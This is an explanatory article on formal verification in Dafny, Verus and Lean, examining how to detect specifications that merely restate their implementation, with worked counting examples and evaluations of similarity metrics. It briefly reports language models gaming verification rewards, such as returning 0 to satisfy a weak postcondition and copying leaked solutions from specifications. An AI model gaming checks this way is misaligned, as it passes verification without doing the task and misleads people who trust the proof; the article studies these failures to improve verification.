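# Heuristics for detecting formal specifications that restate their code

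## What it means for a specification to restate its code

Formal verification uses machine-checked proof to establish that a program satisfies a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. The executable code is the *implementation*. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, while testing covers only a sample. The relevant systems here are Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built into its compiler; Verus, a verifier for Rust programs; and Lean, a proof assistant and functional programming language.

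A proof of this kind is only as informative as its specification. Tan (2026) states in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that Dafny's acceptance of a program shows that the program satisfies the specification in the file, not that it satisfies the one the author intended. The two can differ when someone who already has the code, or a language model that has just written it, writes the specification by describing what the code does. The verifier then compares the code with a description of that same code, so any bug becomes part of the specification. The result is a *restating specification*, whose content comes from the implementation rather than the requirement. Researchers have proposed several *signals*, which are observable features that count as evidence of restating.

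### Contracts, invariants and ghost code

A specification for one function usually has two parts. The *precondition*, written with the keyword `requires` in Dafny and Verus, limits the inputs that a caller may pass. The *postcondition*, written with `ensures`, must hold when the code returns. In an example from the official Dafny tutorial, a method takes integers x and y, returns x + y and x − y, and has the postcondition x − y < x < x + y. Dafny cannot verify the method, because the postcondition is false when y is zero or negative. Adding the precondition 0 < y makes the proof succeed.

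Logicians write the whole arrangement as a Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}: if P holds before the command C runs, then Q holds afterwards. A verifier can translate assignments and branches into logic mechanically. Loops need help, since the tool cannot know in advance how many times the body will run. The programmer therefore supplies a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds on entry to the loop and again after every pass. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, a system in which language models write verified code inside Lean, give the rule for a loop with condition B, body C and invariant I:

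from {I ∧ B} C {I}, conclude {I} while B do C {I ∧ ¬B}.

This leaves three things to prove. The invariant must hold at the start, each run of the loop body must preserve it, and it must imply the postcondition when the loop condition is false. Dafny and Verus pass these to an SMT solver, an automatic prover for formulas about arithmetic and common data structures. In Lean, the user or a model writes the proof, and a small trusted kernel checks it.

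Preconditions, postconditions and invariants are *ghost code*, which is written in the source file for the proof and left out of the executable program by the compiler. Functions can also be ghost. A *ghost function* is used only in specifications and proofs and never runs, so it can include things that no computer could execute, such as a quantifier over all integers. This makes it possible to write a *declarative specification*, which defines the acceptable results without giving a procedure for computing them. But a ghost function can also contain an algorithm, and the one most readily available to the author is usually the one in the implementation.

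### How the three languages separate specification from code

Dafny code is divided mainly into methods and functions. A method contains imperative code, with assignments, loops and side effects. A function has a single expression as its body and no side effects. Specifications can use functions but not methods. Since version 4, Dafny compiles functions by default, and `ghost function` declares one used only for verification.

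When Dafny checks a caller, it expands a function's definition but ignores a method's body and relies only on the method's postconditions. The tutorial demonstrates this with an absolute-value method, `Abs`, whose only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. Dafny cannot prove from this that `Abs(3)` equals 3, but it can if another postcondition states that the result equals x whenever x is non-negative. Specifying the result for every input also requires a postcondition for negative x, and these two cases are the two branches of the code. The tutorial notes that the "body of the method is reflected very closely in the annotations." Modular verification thus encourages restating, because whatever callers need to know about the body has to be repeated in the contract.

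Dafny lets a programmer put the definition in a function and refer to it in a method's postcondition. This gains little for absolute value, since, according to the Dafny tutorial, there is not much point in a method that does exactly what a function does. It is more useful for Fibonacci numbers, where the recursive function follows the mathematical definition but takes exponential time, the method uses a fast loop, and the proof shows that the loop computes the value the function defines. Dafny also has a construct for this pairing, the function-by-method, which gives a function an imperative body that must return exactly the function's value.

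Verus divides Rust code more finely, into three modes (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023). Exec code compiles and runs. Spec code describes properties and proof code establishes them, and Verus erases both before compilation. Spec functions are the Verus counterpart of ghost functions. They must be deterministic and terminate, and they must be purely functional, which rules out loops that update variables. An author carrying a loop over into a spec function, or into a Dafny function, has to rewrite it as recursion or an equivalent expression.

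Lean has no special syntax for contracts. A program is a definition, and a specification is a proposition about it. Propositions have their own type, `Prop`, and the compiler erases them. A typical specification is a predicate that takes an input and an output and returns a proposition. A correctness theorem states that the predicate holds for every valid input and the program's output on it. The theorem has to name the program, so Lean does not stop propositions from referring to the implementation.

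| | Executable code | Specification code | Can specification code call executable code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | methods, ordinary functions | contracts, ghost functions, lemmas | functions yes, methods no |
| Verus | exec functions | contracts, spec functions | no |
| Lean | definitions | propositions | yes |

### The counting example

One small task will serve throughout. The requirement is to count the elements of an array that are below a threshold. In Dafny, with the array as an immutable sequence `a`, the threshold as `t`, and the loop invariants left out, a correct solution is:

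```dafny
method CountBelow(a: seq<int>, t: int) returns (c: nat)
  ensures c == |set i | 0 <= i < |a| && a[i] < t|
{
  c := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |a| {
    if a[i] < t { c := c + 1; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Vertical bars denote the size of a sequence or set. The postcondition is declarative because it requires the result to equal the number of indices whose element is below `t`, without specifying a traversal order or a running total.

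An author could instead specify the method with a ghost function that copies the loop:

```dafny
ghost function CountLoop(a: seq<int>, t: int, n: nat): nat
  requires n <= |a|
{
  if n == 0 then 0
  else CountLoop(a, t, n - 1) + (if a[n - 1] < t then 1 else 0)
}
```

The postcondition becomes `c == CountLoop(a, t, |a|)`. Each part of `CountLoop` has a counterpart in the method. The base case corresponds to the initial assignment of zero, the recursive call to the loop passes already made, and the inner conditional to the `if` in the loop body.

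Now suppose the programmer wrote `a[i] <= t` in the loop instead of `a[i] < t`. On the array [1, 3, 5] with threshold 3, the loop counts 1 and 3 and returns 2, but the right answer is 1. An author who builds the ghost function by reading this loop will also write `<=`.

Dafny then verifies the buggy program, and the proof is short. The loop invariant is that `i` is at most the length of `a` and `c` equals `CountLoop(a, t, i)`. Both sides of the equation start at zero. Each pass of the loop adds one to `c` exactly when `a[i] <= t`, and `CountLoop` at `i + 1` adds one under the same condition, so the two stay equal. When the loop ends, `i` is the length of `a`, and the invariant is the postcondition. The same proof would work for any comparison shared by the loop and its specification, even one that counted every element other than 7.

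The declarative postcondition exposes the bug. On [1, 3, 5] with threshold 3, the set of qualifying indices contains only index 0, so the postcondition requires a result of 1, but the code returns 2. No choice of invariants can therefore make the proof succeed. The counterexample establishes this, while the error message alone would not, since Dafny also reports an error when it cannot automatically prove a true property.

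The declarative version is harder to prove, even when the code is correct. Its proof relies on the fact that moving from `i` to `i + 1` either adds one index to the set or leaves the set unchanged, and an author often has to state that fact in an extra assertion or lemma. The copied version needs no such addition, so anyone who only wants the verifier to accept the file has a reason to copy the code into the specification.

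### Three things that "restates" can mean

In the example the copied specification had three faults at once, and they are separable. One is its origin: the author derived it from the code. Another is its shape, which follows the code's. The last is that it computes the answer by a procedure that the requirement never prescribed. Varying the form of the postcondition and the source of its comparison independently shows how far origin and shape can diverge:

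| Form of the postcondition | Comparison | Source of the comparison | Does the buggy loop verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of indices in a set | `<` | requirement | no |
| recursive ghost function | `<` | requirement | no |
| number of indices in a set | `<=` | buggy code | yes, with the extra assertion |
| recursive ghost function | `<=` | buggy code | yes |

The recursive function has the same structure as the loop, but it still catches the bug when its author took the comparison from the requirement. If the author of the set-based postcondition copied the comparison from the code, the postcondition misses the bug despite its declarative form. Independence from the code protects against the bug, and the postcondition's form does not guarantee that independence.

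Whether a specification was derived from its code is a fact about how it was written, and some research settings derive specifications from code deliberately. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of Lean programming tasks, includes specification inference from code, where a model receives a description and an implementation and must produce a specification with a proof. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for Dafny, rewards a model when the verifier finds its generated specifications consistent with the given code. For the buggy counting loop, a model would receive that reward for the postcondition with `<=` and nothing for the correct one. Deriving a specification from code does no harm if the code is correct, but nobody knows that in advance. A specification written independently of the code can also be wrong, since its author can misread the requirement. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and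 colleagues, 2026) pairs each declarative postcondition in Lean with an executable one and proves that the two agree. Expert review of 300 of its problems still found 9 in which both versions encoded the same misunderstanding.

A specification and its code have a similar shape when a recursion in one matches a loop in the other, or when both contain similar branches or the same expression. This similarity can have innocent causes. The guide to Verus teaches its modes with triangular numbers, the sums 0 + 1 + ... + n. A recursive spec function defines the sum, and a loop computes it by adding the terms in much the same way. Tan verifies the same kind of loop in Dafny against the closed formula n(n + 1)/2, which does not resemble the loop. Both specifications are correct, and both would expose a loop that stopped one term early.

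One can tell whether a specification prescribes a procedure of its own from the specification and the requirement, without looking at the code. Wang and colleagues call this criterion "non-tautology" and have language models judge each postcondition on it. A postcondition should characterise correct outputs and not restate a solution algorithm. A recursive specification is unobjectionable for Fibonacci numbers, because mathematicians define the sequence by that recurrence. For the counting task, a ghost function could sort the array and return the position of the first element that is not below the threshold, or the array's length if there is none. This value is always the right count. The function does not resemble the loop and need not come from any code, but it imposes a sorting procedure that is not part of the requirement, and a reader has to work out why the position equals the count.

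Of these three properties, only shape is visible in the text of the code and its specification. The text does not show whether the specification or the code came first, or what the author was looking at. The requirement is often missing or appears only as a comment in ordinary language, so a tool that reads only the formal text cannot compare the specification with it. Using shape as a signal therefore means inferring something that cannot be observed, and the table shows two ways this can go wrong. The signal would flag the recursive function with `<` as restating its code, which is a *false positive* because the specification is legitimate. It would also miss the set-based postcondition with `<=`, which restates the code without looking like it.

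### Weak specifications

Weakness is a different and better-known defect, in which a specification admits wrong outputs because it requires too little. The first version of `Abs` is weak because a method that always returns 0 also satisfies the postcondition that the result is at least zero. Tan found language models exploiting the same gap during training. The formal postcondition for one programming task, Cowbell Packing, required only a non-negative result, and a model received the full reward for a method that returned 0.

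*DafnyCert* (2026) defines the idea precisely. A specification is weak if a second implementation also verifies but gives a different output from the original on some input, and strong otherwise. The paper also cites IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny, whose specification did not require operations to execute exactly once, although the implementation ensured that they did. It cites IronSpec, an earlier project, which found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug let an incorrect implementation verify.

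By this definition the copied counting specification is strong. `CountLoop` returns one number for each input, so every implementation that verifies must return that number. This holds for both the `<` version and the `<=` version. Unlike a weak specification, which allows too many outputs, a restating one can require a wrong output, so tests of behaviour alone cannot distinguish it from a complete specification. A specification can also have both defects, as when an author reads the loop and writes only that `c` is at most the length of the array.

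Strength in this sense is not always desirable. The Dafny tutorial specifies a search method that may return any index where the key occurs. Two correct implementations can return different indices, so the specification counts as weak, although that freedom may be intended.

### Specification leakage

Code can also copy a solution contained in the specification it was given, which is called *specification leakage*. Gloeckle and colleagues describe the case where the specification contains a computable function that determines the expected output. The implementation can then repeat that function, and the proof only has to show that the function equals itself. Their example is the counting task, under the name `CountLessThan`. The postcondition contains a fold, a functional expression that goes through the array and adds one for each element below the threshold. It requires that the result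 minus the fold be zero and that the fold minus the result be zero. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so the two conditions together mean that the result equals the fold. The model's code computes the same fold and returns it.

Tan reports an equally plain case in Dafny. The specification of a farm-area problem included a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, defined as `a * b - a - b + 1`, and the model's entire solution was a call to the helper.

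Benchmark designers have tried to prevent this through the form of the specification. *CLEVER* (2025), a Lean benchmark of 161 problems, uses only non-computable specifications, built from quantifiers and logical connectives that Lean cannot evaluate, so a model has no program text to copy. Gloeckle and colleagues consider this protection incomplete. The benchmark's Fibonacci specification is an inductive relation between inputs and outputs, and a reader can easily recover the recursive program from it. Their own approach permits specifications that contain a functional solution but requires imperative code, so the model must write a loop and prove that it matches the specification.

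Leakage undermines the claim that the model solved a problem, even if the leaked solution, and so the code that copies it, is correct. When a specification restates its code, it loses its value as an independent check, and a bug can pass as verified. Yet the resulting files can be identical. The two matching folds in `CountLessThan` would look the same if a programmer had written the code first and pasted it into the postcondition. The order is known in a benchmark, because the task fixes the specification before any model writes code, but for a file in an ordinary repository we can be sure of it only if the version history happens to preserve it.

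## Structural similarity between specification and method body

A tool can measure from the text how similar a specification and a method body are in shape, most directly by comparing them as trees. The technique comes from research on *code clones* (duplicated fragments of a program) and on plagiarism in programming courses. Researchers in both fields know a good deal about how such comparisons fail.

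### Computing the score

A parser turns each text into a syntax tree. Operators and keywords become internal nodes, and variables and constants become leaves. *ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a metric for comparing formal statements, builds such trees with Lean's language server. It drops parentheses because the tree already records the grouping.

The tool then renames variables so that a copy with different names still matches. In the examples below, inputs keep their names because the specification and the body share them. The returned variable takes the name of the output. Every other variable becomes v1, v2 and so on, numbered within the construct that introduces it. In *Scalable Source Code Similarity Detection in Large Code Repositories*, Alomari and Harbi (2019) go further and give all kinds of loop the same label. They warn that excessive normalisation creates ambiguities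 and makes matches less accurate. For instance, if every variable had the same label, x − y and y − x would become the same tree.

A *subtree* is a node together with everything below it, so a tree has as many subtrees as nodes. Let S be the collection of subtrees in the specification and B the collection in the body, with repeats counted. Three measures are in common use:

- overlap = |S ∩ B| / |S ∪ B|
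- containment = |S ∩ B| / |B|
- edit similarity = 1 − d / max(|S|, |B|)

Overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, is the number of subtrees the two trees share divided by the number found in either tree. Containment is the share of the body's subtrees that also occur in the specification. Alomari and Harbi use a similar measure that divides by the size of the smaller program, to find one program inside another. In the third formula, d is the *tree edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings of nodes that turns one tree into the other. Liu and colleagues divide it by the size of the larger tree, as does *OpenClassGen* (2025), a collection of Python classes for testing code generation. *LOOPerSet* (2025), a dataset for compiler research, divides it by the total number of nodes in both trees, so the same edits give a smaller distance.

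### The fold in verina_basic_57

The `CountLessThan` example of specification leakage, task verina_basic_57 in the VERINA benchmark, is a good test because Gloeckle and colleagues print both texts and the copying is beyond doubt. The same fold appears three times, and after renaming its tree is:

```
foldl
├─ numbers
├─ fun
│  ├─ v1
│  ├─ v2
│  └─ if
│     ├─ <
│     │  ├─ v2
│     │  └─ threshold
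│     ├─ +
│     │  ├─ v1
│     │  └─ 1
│     └─ v1
└─ 0
```

The fold, written F here, has 14 nodes. The postcondition is `result - F = 0 ∧ F - result = 0`. Each equation has 18 nodes, and the conjunction sign brings the total to 37. The body stores F in a variable and returns it. It has 19 nodes: 14 for the fold, two for the mentions of the variable, and one each for the block, the assignment and the return.

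The two trees share the 14 subtrees of one fold and the two occurrences of the output variable, or 16 in all.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 16 / (37 + 19 − 16) | 0.40 |
| Containment | 16 / 19 | 0.84 |
| Edit similarity | 1 − 21 / 37 | 0.43 |

The edit distance is 21 because the shortest sequence of edits that turns the postcondition into the body deletes 18 nodes, including one entire fold, and relabels three.

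Containment best reflects the obvious fact that the specification contains the body's computation. The other two scores are low mainly because the postcondition includes the fold twice, and the second copy enlarges the specification without adding anything to match. An author could lower them further, without changing containment, by adding true but irrelevant clauses. The scores also depend on small decisions in the tool. If it counts each distinct subtree only once, overlap rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and containment falls to 0.80. With the normalisation in *LOOPerSet*, edit similarity is 0.625 instead of 0.43.

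### A loop and its postcondition

In `CountLessThan`, the specification and the body are both functional expressions, so code copied from one to the other looks the same. The Dafny method `CountBelow` has a 30-node body containing a loop, which cannot appear in a postcondition. The table compares this body with the set-based postcondition and with the ghost function `CountLoop`, which copies the loop. The node counts treat the chained comparison `0 <= i < |a|` as two comparisons and exclude preconditions.

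| Specification | Nodes | Shared subtrees | Overlap | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based postcondition | 19 | 13 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Call to `CountLoop` alone | 7 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Call together with the definition of `CountLoop` | 29 | 12 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

By both measures, the declarative specification is more similar to the code than the copy is. Edit similarity gives the same order, at 0.20 for the set-based postcondition and 0.10 for the bare call. The set-based version contains `i < |a|` and `a[i] < t`, as the loop does, because any description of the task must include the array bounds and the comparison. The ghost function counts down from the end and uses `a[n - 1] < t`, so its comparison doesn't match the loop's. Of the 12 subtrees it shares with the loop, 11 are single variables or constants. The copying becomes visible only after a tool translates the loop into recursion.

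The overlap score is no more useful when the code has the bug described earlier, `<=` in place of `<`. The set-based postcondition copied from the buggy code still scores 0.36, and the correct one, which exposes the bug, scores 0.32. The two differ by only one subtree. A threshold between the two scores would be too finely set to use on any other program.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a related check for Dafny that doesn't use similarity scores. The check walks the syntax tree of each postcondition and accepts the method if at least one `ensures` clause names a predicate or function from a separate specification file. It is meant to catch missing specifications, and would give the wrong results if used to detect restating ones. It would accept the call to `CountLoop` if the author had put that function in the specification file, and it would reject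 the set-based postcondition because it names no function. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningful postcondition written inline can fail the check.

### Copies that the measures miss

Besides translating the code, an author can disguise a copy by moving part of the computation into a helper function and giving the specification its own version of that helper under another name. Renaming variables doesn't reveal the copy, because the two calls still have different labels, as does every subtree that contains them. A tool could give all functions the same label, but then a call to a maximum function would match a call to a minimum function. Comparing the helpers' definitions is safer, if the tool can find them.

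Small algebraic rewrites lower subtree similarity disproportionately, because changing one node changes every subtree that contains it. If both folds in the `CountLessThan` postcondition tested `threshold > n` instead of `n < threshold`, the comparison, the conditional, the function expression and the fold would all stop matching. Containment would fall from 0.84 to 0.63 and overlap from 0.40 to 0.27, although the meaning would be the same. Edit distance would be less affected, rising only from 21 to 24. Reordering the parts of a condition has the same effect, unless the tool sorts the operands of operators such as "and" before comparing.

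Liu and colleagues try to fix this weakness with an improved metric that writes the two statements as an equation and searches for Lean proof steps that bring the trees closer together, so a + b and b + a end up at distance zero. They tested it on 1,247 pairs, each made up of a model's formalisation of a mathematical statement and a reference version. Experts had labelled each pair as equivalent or not. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 70.2% on the larger of two sets and from 64.7% to 67.3% on the smaller.

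These figures are modest given the favourable setting. Both sides of each pair are Lean statements, and Liu and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on those same pairs. Plain edit similarity had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 72.0% on the larger set. The published rates imply that about 74% of those pairs were equivalent, so a rule that accepted every pair would have had a precision of 74% and a higher accuracy than either metric. The gain is clearer on the smaller set, where about 59% of the pairs were equivalent.

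Such repairs also have a limit when applied to specifications and code. The more rewriting a tool allows, the closer its score comes to a test of equivalence. But a specification that determines the output exactly is equivalent to any correct implementation, regardless of who wrote it or what they based it on. A tool that recognized every equivalence would therefore flag the set-based postcondition along with `CountLoop`.

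### Short functions

For very small functions the problem is the opposite one. Mathematicians define the absolute value by cases, and a careful author would probably do the same:

```dafny
method AbsValue(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y == if x < 0 then -x else x
{
  y := if x < 0 then -x else x;
}
```

For absolute value, overlap is 0.73, and containment and edit similarity are both 0.80. This legitimate specification scores far higher than the real copy in `CountLessThan` on overlap and edit similarity, and nearly the same on containment. The specification for the minimum of two numbers gives a similar result, with an overlap of 0.70. Specifying absolute value by stating that y is non-negative and equals either x or −x lowers the overlap to 0.29, but that version is longer and takes readers a moment to recognise.

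Teachers who check student programs for copying have the same difficulty. *Variability-Inducing Requirements for Programs* (Pang and Vahid, 2023) examines five early assignments in a university course, including finding the largest of three numbers and counting the characters in a text. For one assignment in a class of roughly 300 students, the checker listed 490 pairs with scores above 9 out of 10. In the paper's illustration, two programs both score 10 against a third, although one student copied it and the other happened to write nearly the same thing.

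They responded by adding requirements that students could meet in several ways, such as reporting how many times the largest number occurred. The average number of high-scoring pairs per assignment fell from 687 to 135, even though the later class was larger. This suggests that much of the earlier similarity came from tasks that left students little room to differ. Adding requirements is not an option for a function like absolute value, so its specification will still look like its code.

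Strickroth (2021), in *Plagiarism Detection Approaches for Simple Introductory Programming Assignments*, compared several detectors on 616 Java programs with no known copying among them. Each program was about 20 lines long and built around a choice between three cases. Of the 189,420 possible pairs, Plaggie scored 52,209 at 80% similarity or more, and a simple comparison of normalised text scored 79,165 that high. SIM reported 290 pairs. The number of false alarms therefore depends heavily on the tool, and Strickroth judged the output of most of the detectors unusable for a task this small.

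The results were better on a 25-line calculation for which tutors had confirmed 63 copied pairs. At the same 80% threshold, Plaggie flagged 90 pairs, 46 of them confirmed, and JPlag flagged 190, 59 of them confirmed. Strickroth did not calculate precision and recall from such counts because some copying may have gone undetected and even a human reader often cannot tell a copy from a very similar independent solution.

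### Thresholds and program length

Using a similarity score to flag specifications requires a threshold, and studies of code clones give little reason to expect one threshold to work everywhere. *TGMM* (2024), a clone detector based on parse trees, gains precision and loses recall as its similarity threshold and minimum fragment length increase. It assumes that meaningful clones have at least 50 nodes. By the counts above, the body of `CountBelow` has 30 nodes and that of `CountLessThan` has 19, so a detector with that minimum would ignore both.

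Alomari and Harbi found the same dependence on length in 664 business programs. They compared compact fingerprints of the paths through each program and treated two paths as similar if their fingerprints differed in only a few bits. A looser threshold worked for larger programs, and precision increased with program size. The detector left out the shortest paths, which mostly held generic code such as error handling. A specification checker could exclude small functions in the same way, but it would then skip many textbook exercises and benchmark tasks.

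Even among programs of ordinary size, the right threshold varies with the task. In *Threshold-free Code Clone Detection for a Large-scale Heterogeneous Java Repository*, Keivanloo, Zhang and Zou (2015) worked with 330,840 labelled candidate clones from open-source projects. The best threshold was about 0.24 for bubble sort and 0.14 for unpacking zip files, perhaps because bubble sort implementations vary less. Grouping the candidates automatically instead of using a fixed threshold raised the average F-measure (which combines precision and recall) from 0.60 to 0.67.

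Settings also carry over poorly from one collection of code to another. Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and Clark, in *A Comparison of Code Similarity Analysers*, tuned 30 tools and techniques on one set of programs and found that the best settings performed poorly on another, even though both sets were in Java. A postcondition and a loop have less in common than two Java methods, so a threshold borrowed from clone detection would be little more than a guess.

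### Who copied from whom

Overlap and edit similarity are symmetric measures. Swapping the specification and the body leaves the score unchanged, so neither measure can show which was copied from the other. Almost all the plagiarism detectors in Strickroth's comparison are also symmetric, and Pang and Vahid note that instructors looking at a matching pair cannot determine who copied.

Containment is not symmetric, but the asymmetry does not show which text was copied from the other. In `CountLessThan`, the specification contains 84% of the body's subtrees, while the body contains only 43% of the specification's. This difference comes from the sizes of the two texts, in particular from the second fold, and both percentages would be the same if the copying had gone in the other direction.

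It matters whether the specification restates the code or the code follows the specification, because the latter can be a sign of good practice. Lee, Won and colleagues (2012), in *SAFE*, describe an analysis framework for ECMAScript, the standard behind JavaScript, whose implementation they deliberately kept as close as possible to its formal specification. They developed the two in parallel and often found that one revealed cases missing from the other. Where they later optimised the code for speed, they kept the direct translation as a comment. A similarity check would flag much of this work, even though the close match helped the developers find their mistakes.

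No published study appears to have tested structural similarity on pairs of specifications and implementations, so its precision and recall for this purpose are unknown. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) hashes the syntax trees of Verus specifications, but only to compare them with each other and check that a model's output program still has a specification compatible with the one it received. Wang and colleagues tell the model that writes their Lean postconditions that mirroring an algorithm's structure is a defect, but they do not score the postconditions for it. A test would need specifications of known origin, including enough for short functions to show how often an honest author writes the same thing as the code.

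## Ghost functions and recursion that follow the code's control flow

The similarity scores failed on `CountLoop` because they compared a loop directly with a recursive function. A tool can do better by first translating the loop into a recursive function, as an author who copies a loop does by hand, and then comparing the two functions.

### Translating a loop

For `CountBelow`, the translation gives this function:

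```dafny
ghost function CountRun(a: seq<int>, t: int, i: nat, c: nat): nat
  requires i <= |a|
  decreases |a| - i
{
  if i == |a| then c
  else CountRun(a, t, i + 1, if a[i] < t then c + 1 else c)
}
```

The `decreases` clause names a quantity that must shrink with every call, which is how Dafny knows that the recursion ends. Every part of the function comes from the loop:

| In the loop | In `CountRun` |
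|---|---|
| the variables `i` and `c` | two extra parameters |
| their initial values | the arguments of the first call, `CountRun(a, t, 0, 0)` |
| the exit condition | the test for the base case |
| the returned variable `c` | the value of the base case |
| the loop body | the arguments of the recursive call |
| the number of passes left | the `decreases` clause |

The postcondition is then `c == CountRun(a, t, 0, 0)`. On the array [1, 3, 5] with threshold 3, the successive calls take (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) as (i, c). These are the same values the two variables hold as the loop runs.

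The general pattern is short. Suppose a loop starts with its variables x at x₀, continues while B(x) holds, replaces x with F(x) on each pass, and finally returns r(x). Its translation is:

Run(x) = Run(F(x)) if B(x) holds, and r(x) otherwise.

The invariant Run(x) = Run(x₀) is enough to prove that the loop returns Run(x₀). It holds at the start because x is x₀. Each pass preserves it because Run(x) is, by definition, Run(F(x)) whenever B(x) holds. At the end, Run(x) is r(x), the value the loop returns. The argument doesn't depend on what F does, so the same proof works for every loop that terminates, even a buggy one.

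Real loops take more work to translate. If the body makes several assignments in a row, the translation has to substitute the earlier ones into the later ones. A `break` adds another base case, and an inner loop becomes a separate function that the outer one calls.

`CountLoop` is a different translation of the same loop. It works backwards from the number of completed passes, so it does not need `c` as a parameter.

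### Two matching rules

The translation suggests a *copied-loop rule*. A tool translates the method's loop in both ways and compares the results with every recursive function that the postcondition uses. It flags the specification if, after renaming, one of those functions has the same starting values, base case and updates as either translation.

The rule must allow some rewriting. A literal translation into the form of `CountLoop` puts the addition inside the conditional, giving either `CountLoop(a, t, n - 1) + 1` or `CountLoop(a, t, n - 1)`. `CountLoop` itself makes the recursive call once and adds a conditional that equals 1 or 0. The tool must treat the two forms as equivalent. It also needs the definitions of library functions, because the fold in `CountLessThan` is the same recursion as `CountRun`.

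A looser *control-flow rule* ignores the values and compares only the skeleton. It flags a recursive function that distinguishes the same cases as the code and whose shrinking argument is the quantity that limits the number of passes. Two tests count as the same if they involve the same variables, whichever comparison they make. In the counting example, both rules look at verified and unverified files as follows:

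| Comparison in the code | Postcondition | Verifies? | Copied-loop rule | Control-flow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<` | `CountLoop` with `<` | yes | flags | flags |
| `<=` (bug) | `CountLoop` with `<=` | yes | flags | flags |
| `<=` (bug) | `CountLoop` with `<` | no | does not flag | flags |
| `<` | set with `<` | yes | does not flag | does not flag |
| `<=` (bug) | set with `<=` | yes | does not flag | does not flag |

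Both rules correct the worst failure of the similarity scores, which were higher for the set-based postcondition than for the copy of the code. The rules still miss a set-based postcondition if its author took `<=` from the buggy loop.

In a file that verifies, the comparisons in the code and the recursive specification agree, so the copied-loop rule flags `CountLoop` whether its author took the comparison from the requirement or from the loop. A match shows that the proof needs little more than unfolding definitions, but not whether the author copied the specification from the loop. When the code has the bug and the specification does not, the differing comparisons prevent a match, but that file fails to verify, so its author already has a warning.

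### Recursion in the opposite direction

*Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI-assisted proof in Dafny, uses the MaxSub task, which asks for the largest sum of any contiguous part of a sequence. The postcondition requires that some part has the returned sum and that no part has a larger one. It uses a recursive helper, `seqSum`, which adds the first element to the sum of the rest. The code has two nested loops, and the inner one adds elements to a running total, `curr`, from left to right.

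For the sequence [2, 5, 1], `seqSum` computes 2 + (5 + (1 + 0)), while the loop computes ((0 + 2) + 5) + 1. The results are equal, but unfolding the definition of `seqSum` does not show that appending an element increases the sum by that element. Dafny therefore could not prove the invariant that `curr` equals `seqSum` of the elements read so far.

One remedy is to replace `seqSum` with `seqSumRev`, which adds the last element to the sum of everything before it. This matches the loop, so the proof needs only one extra assertion about slices of the sequence. Wang, Guanciale and colleagues advise against this remedy because changing a specification to fit the code makes the specification harder to read and can introduce errors. They prefer to keep `seqSum` in the specification and prove by induction that the two functions are equal.

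In this case, the copied-loop rule flags `seqSumRev`, the version someone reshaped to fit the code, but not `seqSum`. The control-flow rule flags both, since each function shortens the sequence by one element per call and has no other cases. Flagging `seqSum` is a false positive because it only defines what a sum is. The rest of the postcondition quantifies over all contiguous parts and does not follow the nested loops.

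Either rule should apply only to functions that the postcondition uses. An author who keeps `seqSum` in the postcondition may still use `seqSumRev` in an invariant or lemma, where matching the loop is a normal part of proving the code correct.

An author can also easily change the direction of the recursion. For example, they could copy the buggy counting loop into a function `CountFrom(a, t, i)` that counts the elements from position `i` to the end, with `<=` as its comparison. The invariant `c + CountFrom(a, t, i) == CountFrom(a, t, 0)` then proves the code correct without a lemma about reversal. The copied-loop rule misses this copy unless its translator also handles this third form. The control-flow rule catches it, but only because it also flags functions like `seqSum`.

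### Closed formulas and powers

A closed formula, like the one in Tan's triangular-number example, gives the result directly, without recursion. Gloeckle and colleagues print a harder case, in which GPT-5 wrote a loop that adds the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers. The postcondition is:

15 · result = n(2n + 1)(7 + 24n³ − 12n² − 14n).

For n = 2, the right-hand side is 1,230, so the result must be 82, which is 1⁴ + 3⁴. Neither rule flags this specification, because it contains no recursion. The proof is also nontrivial. The model found an invariant that gives the partial sum in a different algebraic form, and needed 82 lines to prove that the two forms agree.

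The rules treat a power written as a formula differently from one written as a recursive function. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of algorithmic problems in Dafny, gives an example in which a model had to count the ways of arranging players in a tournament bracket. The model's code starts the count at 1 and doubles it once for each player after the first. Its postcondition requires the count to equal `exponential(2, |players|-1)`, where `exponential` is a recursive function that multiplies by the base at each step.

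The specification describes the code exactly, but the code counts the wrong thing. With n players, 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of possible sets of match results in a fixed bracket, not the number of ways to arrange the players. The code still passed 85% of the unit tests the model had written for the problem.

Both rules flag this postcondition, which is wrong because it specifies 2ⁿ⁻¹. But they flag it because of `exponential`, which is just the usual definition of a power, and Dafny has no built-in operator for integer powers. If the author had used a power function from a library and the tool had not inspected its definition, neither rule would have flagged the postcondition, even though it would have been just as wrong.

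### Banning recursion and computable definitions

Some benchmark designers forbid the kinds of definition that could contain a copied program, rather than examining each recursive function. These bans are less precise because they exclude legitimate recursion along with copied loops.

One such ban is the requirement in *CLEVER* that every specification be non-computable. The paper illustrates the rule with a task from HumanEval, a collection of 164 Python programming problems. The function must return true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. A computable specification states this as one logical expression, and GPT-4o copied the expression into its code and proved the result by unfolding definitions. The non-computable version has four implications:

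- if the result is true, the list is a palindrome
- if the result is true, the sum is at most w
- if the list is not a palindrome, the result is false
- if the sum is more than w, the result is false

GPT-4o's proof for this version failed. However, the last two implications mean the same as the first two, and none of them requires the result ever to be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies all four. In this example, the rewriting removed the text that a model could copy, but also half of the requirement.

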